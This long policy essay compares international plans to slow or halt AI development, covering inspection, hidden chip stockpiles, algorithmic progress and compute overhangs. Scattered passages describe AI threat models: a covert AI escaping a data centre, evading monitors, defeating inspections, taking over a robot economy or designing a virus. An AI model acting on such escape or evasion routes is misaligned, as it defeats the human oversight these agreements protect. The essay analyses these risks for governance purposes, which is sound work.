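AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an agreement is already technically possible because whole laboratories could be inspected, and that only political will is missing. The article suggests that political will could appear suddenly if AI spread dangerous weapons or caused mass unemployment. It argues that if the United States then slowed its own companies and offered mutual audits, China would have a strong incentive to agree.

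Friedman thinks the politics is the hard part and that better inspections won't solve it. Both governments may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should lead. Plan A offers China access to American research and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Chinese leaders would see an agreement that preserved a clear American lead as containment. They could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their control. Friedman also thinks Plan A's inspections are further from ready than AI Frontiers suggests, since core work on several of them has not started or is behind schedule, according to the project's own assessment.

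The people who wrote Plan A don't expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the writers give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, while Friedman reports a range of 3–15%.

### The argument that China would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would gladly sign an agreement and then break it. They expect American courts to make US companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies didn't have to. They also argue that China would benefit from slowing its rivals because it is behind. They compare the conduct they expect from China with Germany's after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control.

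They also argue that meaningful inspections are almost impossible, in a part of the article that they say Claude largely wrote. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without changing anything an inspector could count. This is a good objection to an agreement about how people use AI, but it is weaker against limits on training, because training needs thousands of expensive chips, a great deal of electricity and large buildings. Friedman, who is sceptical of Plan A, accepts that large data centres and advanced chip factories are easier to observe than ordinary software.

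The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s but secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. That treaty had no inspections, whereas both AI plans would put inspectors from each country inside the other's facilities. It is less clear whether they could find a secret project outside those facilities. Suspicion would also be mutual, since MIRI expects China to assume that the United States is hiding chips.

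The argument that China would cheat fits poorly with Bessent's objection that it wouldn't pause. If an agreement would favour China as much as Dodge and Hochberg believe, persuading China to sign should be fairly easy. Keeping the United States in the agreement might then be harder, particularly if American companies believed their competitors were breaking the rules.

### Industry and the public

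AI companies would probably oppose a shutdown more strongly than a gradual slowdown, because their investors have paid for data centres on the expectation of better models. The pacing that Amodei and OpenAI support would let development continue as evidence of safety improved, which is closer to Plan A. But companies might fight Plan A too. One of its authors accepts that companies would lose trade secrets if they had to publish their research, and might have a legal case for compensation. Friedman adds that an American president can't impose all this by order alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts would hear the companies' claims.

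A shutdown may win voters' support more easily than Plan A. One of Plan A's authors thinks a shutdown would probably be somewhat harder to achieve politically, but says this isn't obvious, because it would appeal more to people who distrust the technology industry. Under Plan A, AI would automate much of the economy before the handover, and many of the voters whose support the plan needed might fear losing their jobs. A shutdown is also easy to explain, since companies could not train new AI until there was a very strong consensus that they should.

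These are guesses about how people would react. Public support could help pass a law in the United States, and Sanders's bill shows that a ban now has at least one sponsor in the Senate. Public support would do less to bring China into an agreement or to keep later presidents from leaving it.

Governments could start without choosing between the plans. Friedman would begin with notices of large training runs, crisis hotlines and visits to declared civilian data centres, with some relief from export controls in return. MIRI's staged path starts similarly, and both Plan A and Plan S would then halt new training. The plans would diverge when Plan A's halt ended after about a year. By then, the two governments would know much more about whether their inspections worked and whether they could trust each other to continue.

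## Better algorithms, hidden chips and stockpiled compute

An agreement can stop working even if no government leaves it. Researchers may find ways to train the same AI with less compute, a government may hide some chips from inspectors, and chips made during a pause would speed up the race if the pause ended. These problems grow with time, which counts against the long plan. But Plan A deliberately adds to the world's chips, so ten years of it could leave far more computing power available for a race than thirty years of a strict halt.

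### How long a limit on compute would last

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to train an AI to a given capability falls about threefold each year. The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the agreement's limit of 10^24. At the historical rate, developers could reach the same capability within the limit after

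ln(500) / ln(3) = 6.21 / 1.10 ≈ 5.7 years.

AI as capable as 2025's best would pose little new threat, since people would have been using it throughout the pause. But progress would continue. After ten years, a training run at the limit would achieve what would have taken 6 × 10^28 FLOP with 2025's methods, more than 100 times the compute of that year's largest run. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence. At about the same time, developers could match 2025's best AI with less than 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval.

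Governments could keep lowering the limits, but the limits would soon have to cover very small computers. To give the same protection after about two and a half years, the largest cluster that inspectors ignore would have to shrink from 16 chips to one. After ten years, the equivalent of the 10^24 limit would be a run that a single H100 could finish in about five hours. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumers' computers. MIRI doubts that this is possible and thinks it would be wrong to try.

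Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Another such invention would shorten the 5.7 years to 3.9, and governments might get little warning. MIRI also worries that kinds of AI other than today's neural networks might need so little compute that the limit would not stop them.

The historical rate may be out of date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This doesn't show how much faster algorithms improved, because more compute also makes AI more capable. A change like the arrival of reasoning models might also happen only once.

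The table shows how much the pace matters.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until 2025's best AI fits within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the historical pace | 1.1 | 57 |
| Half | 1.7 | 11 |
| The historical pace | 3 | 5.7 |
| 1.9 times, as in METR's estimate for overall progress at Anthropic | 8 | 3.0 |

The last row is hypothetical, since it assumes that algorithms alone sped up as much as Anthropic's models did overall. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could no longer run the large experiments that show them what works. One reader of Plan A thinks about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, and if a limit on compute prevented all of that 90%, the limit would last about 57 years even without a ban on research. The AI Futures Project lists the size of this effect as a question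 for further investigation, so the 90% is not a reliable figure. Existing AI could also still help with any research that continued.

### Restricting research

For the limit on training to keep new AI below the 2025 level throughout a 30-year halt, algorithmic progress would have to slow to less than a fifth of its historical pace. This is the basic argument for restricting research. MIRI calls such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but sees no way to avoid them.

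Officials would first have to decide what to restrict. MIRI's draft leaves this to a technical body, and one of its authors has admitted that they don't yet have good answers about the details. Plenty of research has more than one use. For instance, officials could reasonably have classed training on people's ratings as either safety research or something to ban.

Plan A would also regulate algorithms, and one critic imagines how this might go. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its chatbot smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, and that the paper leaves out details needed to reproduce the method. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worried that an ocean data centre would harm fish. By the time it has consulted its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the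 method. Months later, tests suggest that the method may make AI more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade other world leaders to give it up.

The critic doubts that regulators could slow progress more than twofold this way, and expects the companies most willing to bend the rules to benefit most. With a twofold slowdown, the limit would last about 11 years, roughly as long as Plan A needs but far too short for the long plan. A complete ban might work better than the system in the story, because officials wouldn't have to judge each new product. But they would still have to recognise banned research when researchers called it something else.

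A ban could also slow alignment research, which is the purpose of the pause. One of Plan A's authors thinks MIRI's ban is a mistake for this reason. He would rather find out which experiments are safe and do alignment research on the most capable models people can study without much risk. A colleague adds that people probably can't solve alignment without improving algorithms. A defender of the draft replies that researchers who needed more compute could ask the international body for it, and independent experts could check that the request was genuine.

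Exemptions like that might work for a few large projects, but they would work badly for research made up of many quick attempts, such as Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which AIs tried dozens of training methods in two days. Those runs were small enough to escape any limit on compute, but some of the methods might have fallen under a research ban. Officials could approve a whole programme of experiments in advance, but they would then have to trust the researchers to stay within it. MIRI's proposed list of permitted methods would help with familiar techniques but be little use for new ones, which alignment research is supposed to produce.

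### How many chips somebody could hide

Better algorithms would be most dangerous in the hands of a developer that inspectors didn't know about. Large numbers of chips have already been smuggled in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had obtained the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s this way by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Many of these chips may be in ordinary data centres, where inspectors could find them once China had signed an agreement. But inspectors could not trace them through official sales records, and the range of estimates is so wide that a government could understate its stock without obviously contradicting them.

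According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to locate 98.5% of the chips that exist when the deal begins. Its study of covert projects, quoted in a discussion of AI 2040, estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the effort starts a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the rules competently. One of Plan A's authors gives the middle estimate as roughly 0.5% and suspects that an American project could hide a similar share. The same author puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal, or coming close enough to force the governments to act, at around 20%.

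These numbers are more consistent than they seem. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors would miss is close to the top of the range for what one project could divert, so it is closer to a bad case than a typical one. Some missing chips would also be broken, or scattered among owners who had no plans to build anything. The 20% is a probability, not a share of the chips, and it depends on whether a government tries, how many chips it gets, whether anyone catches it, and how fast it can work.

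The 1.5% is also ambiguous, because Astral Codex Ten applies it both to all existing chips and to China's alone. In Plan A, China has about 8% of the world's compute when the deal begins. If it hid 1.5% of its own chips, the hidden chips would make up only 0.12% of the world's compute. To reach 0.5%, it would have to hide about 6% of its own.

### How long a covert project would need

The AI Futures Project's best guess in AI 2040 is that having a tenth of the compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The scenario has about 200 million H100 equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, around half of them used for AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading company would have used a fifth of that half, or 20 million, and finished its intelligence explosion in a year. A covert project with 0.5% of the world's total would have one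 million, a twentieth as many, and would take about ten years (6^1.3, where 1.3 is the base-ten logarithm of 20).

| Hidden chips | H100 equivalents | Years to do what the company would have done in one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's chips | 240,000 | 31 |
| The covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 18 |
| 0.5% of the world's chips | 1 million | 10 |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | 4 |

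Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with the missing 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade". By these rough calculations, that is right if the 1.5% is a share of China's chips, but much too long if it is a share of the world's. According to a reader who worked out the dates, the covert project in the scenario's own branch reaches top-expert level in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044, roughly 14 years after the pause. The calculations leave out several things that could shorten or lengthen the time needed. A project could copy methods published by legal companies, but it would start with AI that couldn't yet automate programming, and it would have to work in secret.

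Its chips would also wear out. The critic who told the story about the Indian company believes most chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed ten years would have to replace all its chips at least once, with new ones from factories that inspectors were watching. Using chips less heavily would make them last longer but slow the work.

The uncertainty about speed helps explain the 20% risk. With one million chips, the AI Futures Project's range is 5 to 15 years, so a project that would usually take a decade might take much less. Even so, 20% looks rather high. If there were a 50% chance that either government tried, 40% of attempts would have to get ahead of the deal or close to it, and the author who gave the estimate thinks a serious attempt may be unlikely. He still considers the collapse of the agreement the larger danger in the first ten years.

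Covert projects are a bigger problem for the long plan, because a project that needs 15 years would finish too late to disrupt a ten-year slowdown but well before the end of a 30-year halt. Legal AI under Plan A would also stay ahead of a small covert project for some time. One of the plan's authors imagines a halt in 2040, with negotiations about restarting AI dragging on. In this scenario, a covert project with 100,000 chips has found methods ten to a hundred times as efficient as those of 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research.

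The critic is less worried. He thinks governments frightened enough to accept such a halt might not want to cheat, and he puts the chance that spies would find a covert project above 70%. He also argues that a secret AI could do less damage in a world with few chips and robots. It would have to build factories and weapons first, which other countries would probably notice, whereas under Plan A it could try to take over an enormous existing robot economy. This is a good point unless the AI could do great harm without much equipment, for example by designing a virus.

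Starting early would help either plan. If an agreement began before AI had automated much of its own research, hidden chips would be less useful, and a covert project would have more work left to do. One of Plan A's authors is much more worried about deals that begin after AI can do all the programming than about one that begins a year before that, as in the scenario.

### Why Plan A keeps building data centres

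Plan A proposes that most progress come from additional chips, because chips are easier to guard than ideas. Governments can inspect a data centre, but they can't take back a method once it is widely known. More compute would also let developers absorb the safety tax, but it would leave a much larger compute overhang if the deal failed.

The researcher Tom Davidson makes this criticism in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026). In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to the start of 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

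| If the deal failed in | Compute, compared with 2030 | An explosion would go faster by a factor of | One that would have taken a year would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | about two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | about 600 | less than a day |

The second row is hard to take literally, because training runs and experiments have steps that more chips can't shorten, just as more AI researchers can't speed up every part of alignment research. But even two weeks would leave people almost no time to notice that something was wrong, let alone repeat the careful halts that Kokotajlo expects to need. Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt it. They could immediately use methods that regulators had banned as too dangerous, because companies would have been required to publish them.

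This could make the deal less stable and its failure worse. If one secret intelligence explosion could give a country superintelligence within a week, every government would have a reason to strike first in case another did. Growth in the world's compute would also make cheating harder to rule out. One million hidden chips would be 0.5% of 200 million but only 0.005% of 20 billion. Plan A's standard is 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of compute. With 20 billion H100 equivalents in the world, the unverified 0.1% would be 20 million, as many as the leading company used in the example above.

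How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If a misaligned AI was 99% likely to take over anyway, a faster explosion could hardly increase the danger. But Davidson also considers a world where a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%. In that world, Plan A could cause an explosion, which it was meant to prevent.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

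The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, and Plan A includes an unusual answer called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could easily defend its chips, which would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other side. If the deal failed, each country could destroy its own data centres as it left so that the other couldn't take them. If it left them intact, the other country would attack them.

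Plan A chooses these places because the outcome would be less certain if the data centres were far from the rival. Their owner might seize and hold them, the two countries might fight over them, or neither might bother to destroy them. Each country would keep a smaller stock of chips in storage, in about the same proportions as before the deal, so that both could return to something like the old balance. Mongolia doesn't have nearly enough electricity now, but Plan A points out that companies would need to build new power stations wherever they put the chips.

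Davidson doubts that governments could react fast enough. If detecting a violation took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its AI to safety. That country could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, or disable the shutdown system in advance and fly in troops to protect the data centres. He suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own chips and training AIs everywhere to refuse to help defeat the inspections, although people trying to strengthen the inspections would need much the same help.

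The arrangement would become harder to run if a third power caught up. If Europe had data centres near both the United States and China, neither country could destroy all of them alone. Each would have to trust its main rival to destroy the rest, and Europe could join one of them against the other.

Davidson is most worried that nobody would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects an attack in return. The same fear of retaliation would discourage the attack that Plan A relies on. If China found the United States cheating and destroyed its data centres, it would expect to lose its own. It might also end up further behind. In 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the chips in storage and China has 8%. Destroying all the compute outside storage would increase the American advantage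 from 1.75 times China's compute to 10 times.

Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either if the other side still had chip factories and billions of robots to build replacements. Plan A also puts the factories and robots where the rival can destroy them, so carrying out the threat would mean wrecking most of the physical economy. Chinese leaders would do this only if they were sure that a fast intelligence explosion was worse. Later leaders might not be sure, and a few days of indecision could be too long a delay.

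As one possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. But this would give AI systems control over an enormous military decision, perhaps years before people knew how to align them. A false alarm could also destroy much of the world economy.

### Fewer chips instead

Davidson would reverse the priorities, at least at first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, while companies slowly made AI more capable through better software. If the agreement failed, there would be far fewer chips for a race. But developers would probably need less readable designs sooner, and better methods would leak to covert projects more easily than chips would. He suggests tighter security, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed for chips that covert projects don't have.

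He isn't sure this would be safer, but thinks it is the better place to start. If better software turned out to be too dangerous, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take time. If they started with chips and then found that they couldn't reliably destroy them, they would have to persuade people to give up something hugely valuable. He remains sympathetic to Plan A as a whole. AI 2040 invites others to work out a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, and accepts that it would be easier to enforce. One supporter of that approach thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years.

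Halting training alone would leave the overhang in place. If governments stopped training but let factories keep making chips, the chips would pile up. Even if compute grew at the slower rate of about 58% a year that Plan A assumes after 2034, the world would have a hundred times as much after ten years. A race would then go about 25 times faster than one at the start of the halt. One commenter on Plan S argues that this could make a long shutdown worse than no shutdown, so they would limit both chip production and research into more efficient chips.

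MIRI's agreement is better on this point because it would restrict chip research and allow limits on production. The stock of chips would stay level if factories made only enough to replace broken ones. It would shrink if they made fewer, and any later race would then begin more slowly than one today. But the computing power that companies had used for training would remain, and better algorithms would make it more dangerous. A strict halt can therefore keep the overhang small only if it limits both chips and research on algorithms.

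Some people would go further and dismantle the factories, including the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The critic of Plan A's regulators estimates that the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train leading AI again, which would give governments time to agree on another pause. Chinese engineers have reportedly spent years trying to copy the most advanced of these machines, and had a prototype in 2025 that had not yet made working chips. Rebuilding might be faster if the original engineers and some of their suppliers were still available. A small covert stock of chips would also become relatively more powerful if no new ones were being made.

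### Open research and secret research

How much a covert project can copy depends on what others publish. One of Plan A's authors has compared three policies, assuming that better methods and data account for half of AI progress and training compute for the other half. A covert project could learn the methods by reading about them, but it would have to steal a finished model to benefit from someone else's training compute.

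| Policy | Share of progress that leaks to covert projects | Safety information that reaches the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish almost all their methods but protect their models | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors see the methods and release agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The first figure assumes that 67% of the progress in methods and 10% of the progress in finished models would leak (0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38%). These are one person's guesses, but they show why openness suits a plan that relies on extra chips. If nearly all progress came from better methods, about two-thirds of it would leak under the most open policy. Davidson's alternative would therefore need much more secrecy than Plan A.

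Plan A accepts the leaks because outsiders could help regulators judge which methods are dangerous. One author would give up several years of delay for better decisions of this kind. Openness is also supposed to weaken companies' incentive to look for faster methods. But scientists like to publish, so letting them do so might attract more of them. When an interviewer raised this, one author agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators, not on openness alone. The plan would also steer companies towards methods that need too much compute for a covert project to use.

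One opponent of publishing AI research openly cites the secrecy governments have imposed on radar and nuclear weapons research. He would let only people with security clearances see advanced AI research, and would have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. He expects secrecy to slow the whole field because most progress has come from researchers sharing ideas. A Plan A co-author replies that restricting what people can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases.

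Another reader objected that if American and Chinese officials watched the same secret research under this scheme, both governments would learn of any method that made superintelligence possible with few chips, and they are the two governments best able to run a covert project. Secrecy would keep the method from everyone else, but each government would still have to trust the other not to use it. MIRI's ban avoids this problem only if nobody discovers such a method.

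Governments could start with secrecy and publish more later, but they could not take back a method once it was published. This is a reason to be careful at first about publishing anything that would greatly reduce the compute needed for dangerous AI. It is a weaker reason to keep everything secret, because regulators would then have very little outside help with their first decisions about what to allow.

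## Deciding when to stop and when to resume

Under either plan, regulators would have to decide at what level AI development should stop and, later, whether it was safe to continue. Carlsmith (2026) thinks people need to be able to build new AI safely, judge how risky the next step is, and hold back when necessary (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). A treaty would help them hold back, but regulators who misjudged the risk could still stop too late or resume too soon.

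### Stopping before AI can automate research

MIRI wants governments to stop AI development before anyone creates AI that could automate AI research. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a cautious limit. It also argues that training limits would not be enough once AI could do much of the research, because people could use that AI to find methods that need fewer chips.

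Postponing one large training run may do little to delay dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project calculates that a six-week postponement, while research continues, would delay it by only two or three days. This suggests that companies can make a lot of progress between large training runs, though a ban on all such runs would do far more than one postponement. Keeping new models out of AI research would also help more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. On generous assumptions, Lifland expects this to delay top-expert-level AI by three and a half to five months. Both of his estimates have wide margins of error.

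Stopping also takes time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to braking before a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A treaty's monitoring equipment alone would take one to two years to prepare. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated its own research by the end of 2028, so governments that wanted the equipment working by then would have to start preparing it almost immediately.

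### The cost of stopping too soon

The argument for pausing late is clearest for a single company. If nobody can arrange a global pause, Alexander would have careful companies use their lead to pause at the last possible moment, when their AI is on the brink of superintelligence. He calls this dangerous. But a company can use a six-month lead only once, and its researchers would learn more from AI similar to the kind they had to align. If they paused two years earlier, they might use up the lead studying AI that worked quite differently.

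Political support for a treaty may also run out. If governments halted AI development in 2027 and nothing bad happened, voters might tire of the restrictions before AI reached the level at which a halt would be most useful, and then refuse to support a second halt. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting progress and later resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder. He would rather have governments adjust the speed of development, though he admits nobody knows how this would work.

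These arguments are good if the time available is short and fixed, but weaker if governments can extend an agreement. Stopping too late is also a more serious mistake than stopping too soon. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of regulating AI too much minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. A government that stopped too soon could usually resume development, but one that stopped too late might not get a second chance. The exception is an early halt that used up all the political support a halt would ever get.

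### Whether AI has already passed MIRI's limit

In its 2025 draft, MIRI cited experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. AI has not reached that point. Amodei writes that it can't yet build a successor that builds its own successor without any human help, but may soon be able to. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

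But MIRI wants extra controls once AI can "substantially automate" AI development. Today's AI arguably can, since it does most of the large companies' programming. According to *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, AI has taken over more research tasks from people with each recent model release. A halt now would probably still be early enough to prevent fully automated research, but too late for the simple version, in which governments limit training and mostly let people use existing models as they like.

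Governments would therefore have to keep the best existing models out of AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by Lifland and a colleague, considers several ways to do this while companies are still developing AI. A lag would limit researchers to models that are at least a set number of months old, and a freeze would bar them from using any model above a chosen capability level. Governments could also cap the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Lifland would ideally combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with a lag or a freeze. During a halt, a lag would soon stop working because even the newest models would become old enough to use, so governments would need a freeze.

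A freeze would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to find out what people were asking models to do, even on chips that were running legally. They couldn't take back the best open-weight models, which are only about four months behind the frontier. Running thousands of copies of a model takes many chips, so tracking chips would at least limit how much secret research anyone could do. Like a ban on research, a freeze could also hinder alignment work.

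### Conditions for resuming

MIRI suggests several possible conditions for lifting a halt but leaves the exact terms open. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and there would have to be an established consensus about which methods work for superintelligence. MIRI also lists strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

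A long record of solved problems would be valuable, but researchers would have solved them only on AI no stronger than the halt allowed, so they would still have to judge whether their methods would work on smarter systems. Agreement among experts would help less if they had all accepted the same persuasive mistake.

Plan A requires less certainty at first, but companies would have to present a new safety case before each advance. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case consists of objectives that a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. For an AI just below top-expert level, one objective might be that it can't escape from its data centre. The company could argue that independent monitors would catch any attempt, and support this with tests in which other AIs tried to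 get past the monitors. The scope might be 100,000 copies in one guarded building. The company would need a new case to run ten million copies or connect them to the internet.

Westover doubts that companies can do this for AI capable enough to be dangerous, because he says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that such a model is safe. He argues that officials would have to make judgements without a principled basis while under great pressure to let development continue, and that companies might continue dangerous development with official approval. He is criticising rules that companies could adopt now, but Plan A has the same problem unless researchers solve it during the slowdown. One Plan A author has estimated that companies would have less than a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases if they built top-expert-level AI within four years. Plan A's scenario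 allows about six years from the start of the halt, and companies could rely on containment until their AI reached that level.

Developers might also resume for reasons unrelated to safety. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) supports a pause in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if others don't pause too. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Under this plan, the United States would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

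| Proposal | When development could resume | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | After years of solved alignment problems and a consensus on methods, among other conditions | The United States and China, unanimously |
| Plan A, up to top-expert level | After a safety case for each advance | The two governments together |
| Plan A, beyond top-expert level | When people are very confident in alignment | The two governments together |
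| Plan S | After at least three to five years, and then slowly | The two governments together |
| A pause by one company | If other companies don't pause | The company |
| An American pause during talks | If the talks fail and China seems determined to race | The US government |

A company or country that resumed because its rivals hadn't stopped might know little more about the danger than when it paused.

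### Who would decide, and under what pressure

Because MIRI's Executive Council would have to be unanimous, either the United States or China could block a restart. This veto would guard against haste, but a government could also use it for other reasons, such as a fear that its companies would fall behind once development resumed. A veto would be less drastic under Plan A, because it would stop the next advance but leave AI running at its current level.

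The economic pressure would probably be greater under Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend shares out some of the proceeds from AI. Officials would be regulating the industry that provided most people's income. After a long halt, companies would have less money for lobbying, but governments might badly want the growth they had missed.

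Amodei thinks governments should be able to block dangerous training and deployment through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, though he expects contested judgement calls under any process. He thinks companies would be worse judges because they would weigh the public's safety against their own interests.

If governments built AI together, they could also make it harder for project managers to ignore bad news. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends mandatory reports at regular intervals, and also whenever compute passes a threshold or someone detects a worrying capability. Staff would have whistleblower protections and formal ways to dissent. The project would keep checking whether it was on track to control AI smarter than people, and stay ready to turn back if it wasn't. These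 measures could help with either plan, but someone would still have to act on the reports.

Leaders may also have a personal reason to hurry. One participant in the shutdown debate notes that most leaders are over 50 and might die before a long halt ended, while superintelligence might produce medicine that saved them. The participant fears that some would privately accept a 20% or higher risk of extinction. Others reply that most ordinary people would refuse even a 5% risk, and that many people dismiss radical life extension as science fiction.

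Some people worry that development would never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a huge flow of investment, and that a pause that broke this momentum would probably turn into a long AI winter. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never being warm again. She considers it unlikely that people would go without AI progress for an extremely long time, because they wouldn't forget about something so valuable.

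Restarting an industry can be slow. American companies built almost no nuclear reactors for decades, and the two that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were years late and cost more than twice as much as planned. But this is a reason to expect a delay rather than a permanent stop. People who think the remaining risk is high might even welcome a slow restart.

### Arnold's argument for a simple rule

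Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 that a shutdown would be simpler than what he called a controlled takeoff. In a controlled takeoff, developers keep making AI more capable, but slowly and carefully, and use closely controlled AI for much of the alignment research. Plan A is a detailed plan for a controlled takeoff.

Arnold points out that both approaches begin by moving AI chips to places where inspectors can monitor them. Persuading governments to agree to this would be extremely difficult. Leaders who did agree would probably be worried enough to consider other expensive measures too, so a full shutdown might not be much harder to achieve.

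A controlled takeoff would need many more things to go right than a shutdown would. Officials would have to tell safe training runs from unsafe ones, sometimes when the difference in danger was slight. They would also have to keep companies from taking over the regulator, and avoid creating a bureaucracy that knew little about AI and handed out permits as favours. Under a shutdown, they would only have to refuse every large run. Arnold thinks rivals could agree on "everyone just stop" more easily than on a plan to work out alignment as they went along. He concedes that a ban on research would still require some difficult decisions, such as whether to allow studying a model's inner workings.

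Arnold also thinks commercial pressure distorts judgement. When a rival is about to release a better model and the evidence about safety is unclear, it is convenient for a company to decide that its own safeguards are good enough. Either approach could remove this pressure if a trusted outside body controlled the chips and decided when the next run could begin. Arnold considers a controlled takeoff much better than the present race, but he wants people to compare a shutdown with a controlled takeoff that would work, rather than one that only looks careful.

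His argument is good for the first years of an agreement, when officials would have little experience and would need clear rules. But a shutdown is less simple now than it was in 2025. If officials also had to decide which uses of existing AI counted as research, they would make many small judgements from the start.

### A restart that is too fast

A temporary shutdown must also end in controlled scaling, so it only postpones the difficult judgements. Officials might make better judgements after years of preparation. Lifland, who prefers Plan A, agrees that the extra time should help.

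One reader objected that a shutdown might end after some years, and developers might then rush through the remaining stages with about as much risk as if there had been no shutdown. Chips stockpiled during the shutdown would make a rapid restart even more dangerous. A successful controlled takeoff would instead slow every stage, and the reader thought a short shutdown could be useful to prepare for a controlled takeoff.

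Arnold replies that people who still controlled the timing could also choose to go slowly after a shutdown. If so, a rapid restart is mainly a danger when an agreement collapses. People who expect a collapse within a decade have a strong reason to begin careful scaling early, while those who expect the agreement to last can wait.

Another reader thought a controlled takeoff was more achievable because governments would continue AI projects, openly or secretly, even if a treaty banned private research. Arnold asked why they wouldn't also break the rules of a controlled takeoff. The reader mostly meant open projects, in which a few governments would ideally share their results. That would itself be a controlled takeoff. Secret projects would threaten either approach, since both depend on the same monitoring, but governments might have less reason to run them if a controlled takeoff let them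 develop some AI legally.

One proposal tries to avoid having to decide when to stop and when to resume. Governments would slow AI development so that as much progress as AI made in 2025 would take five to ten years, and keep that pace until superintelligence arrived. But regulators would have to measure progress well enough to control it, and AI would keep getting stronger even if alignment research fell behind. A critic would prefer to stop at each level until there was broad agreement that people understood the most powerful existing AI, but then someone would have to decide when people understood enough.

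### Whether the long plan has an exit

Some critics say MIRI's plan has no way to end the halt. The plan lists possible conditions for lifting it, but doesn't describe in detail how development would restart. Arnold replies that the governing body could change the rules once researchers produced credible safety cases. He thinks it is better to leave the details to people who will know more by then.

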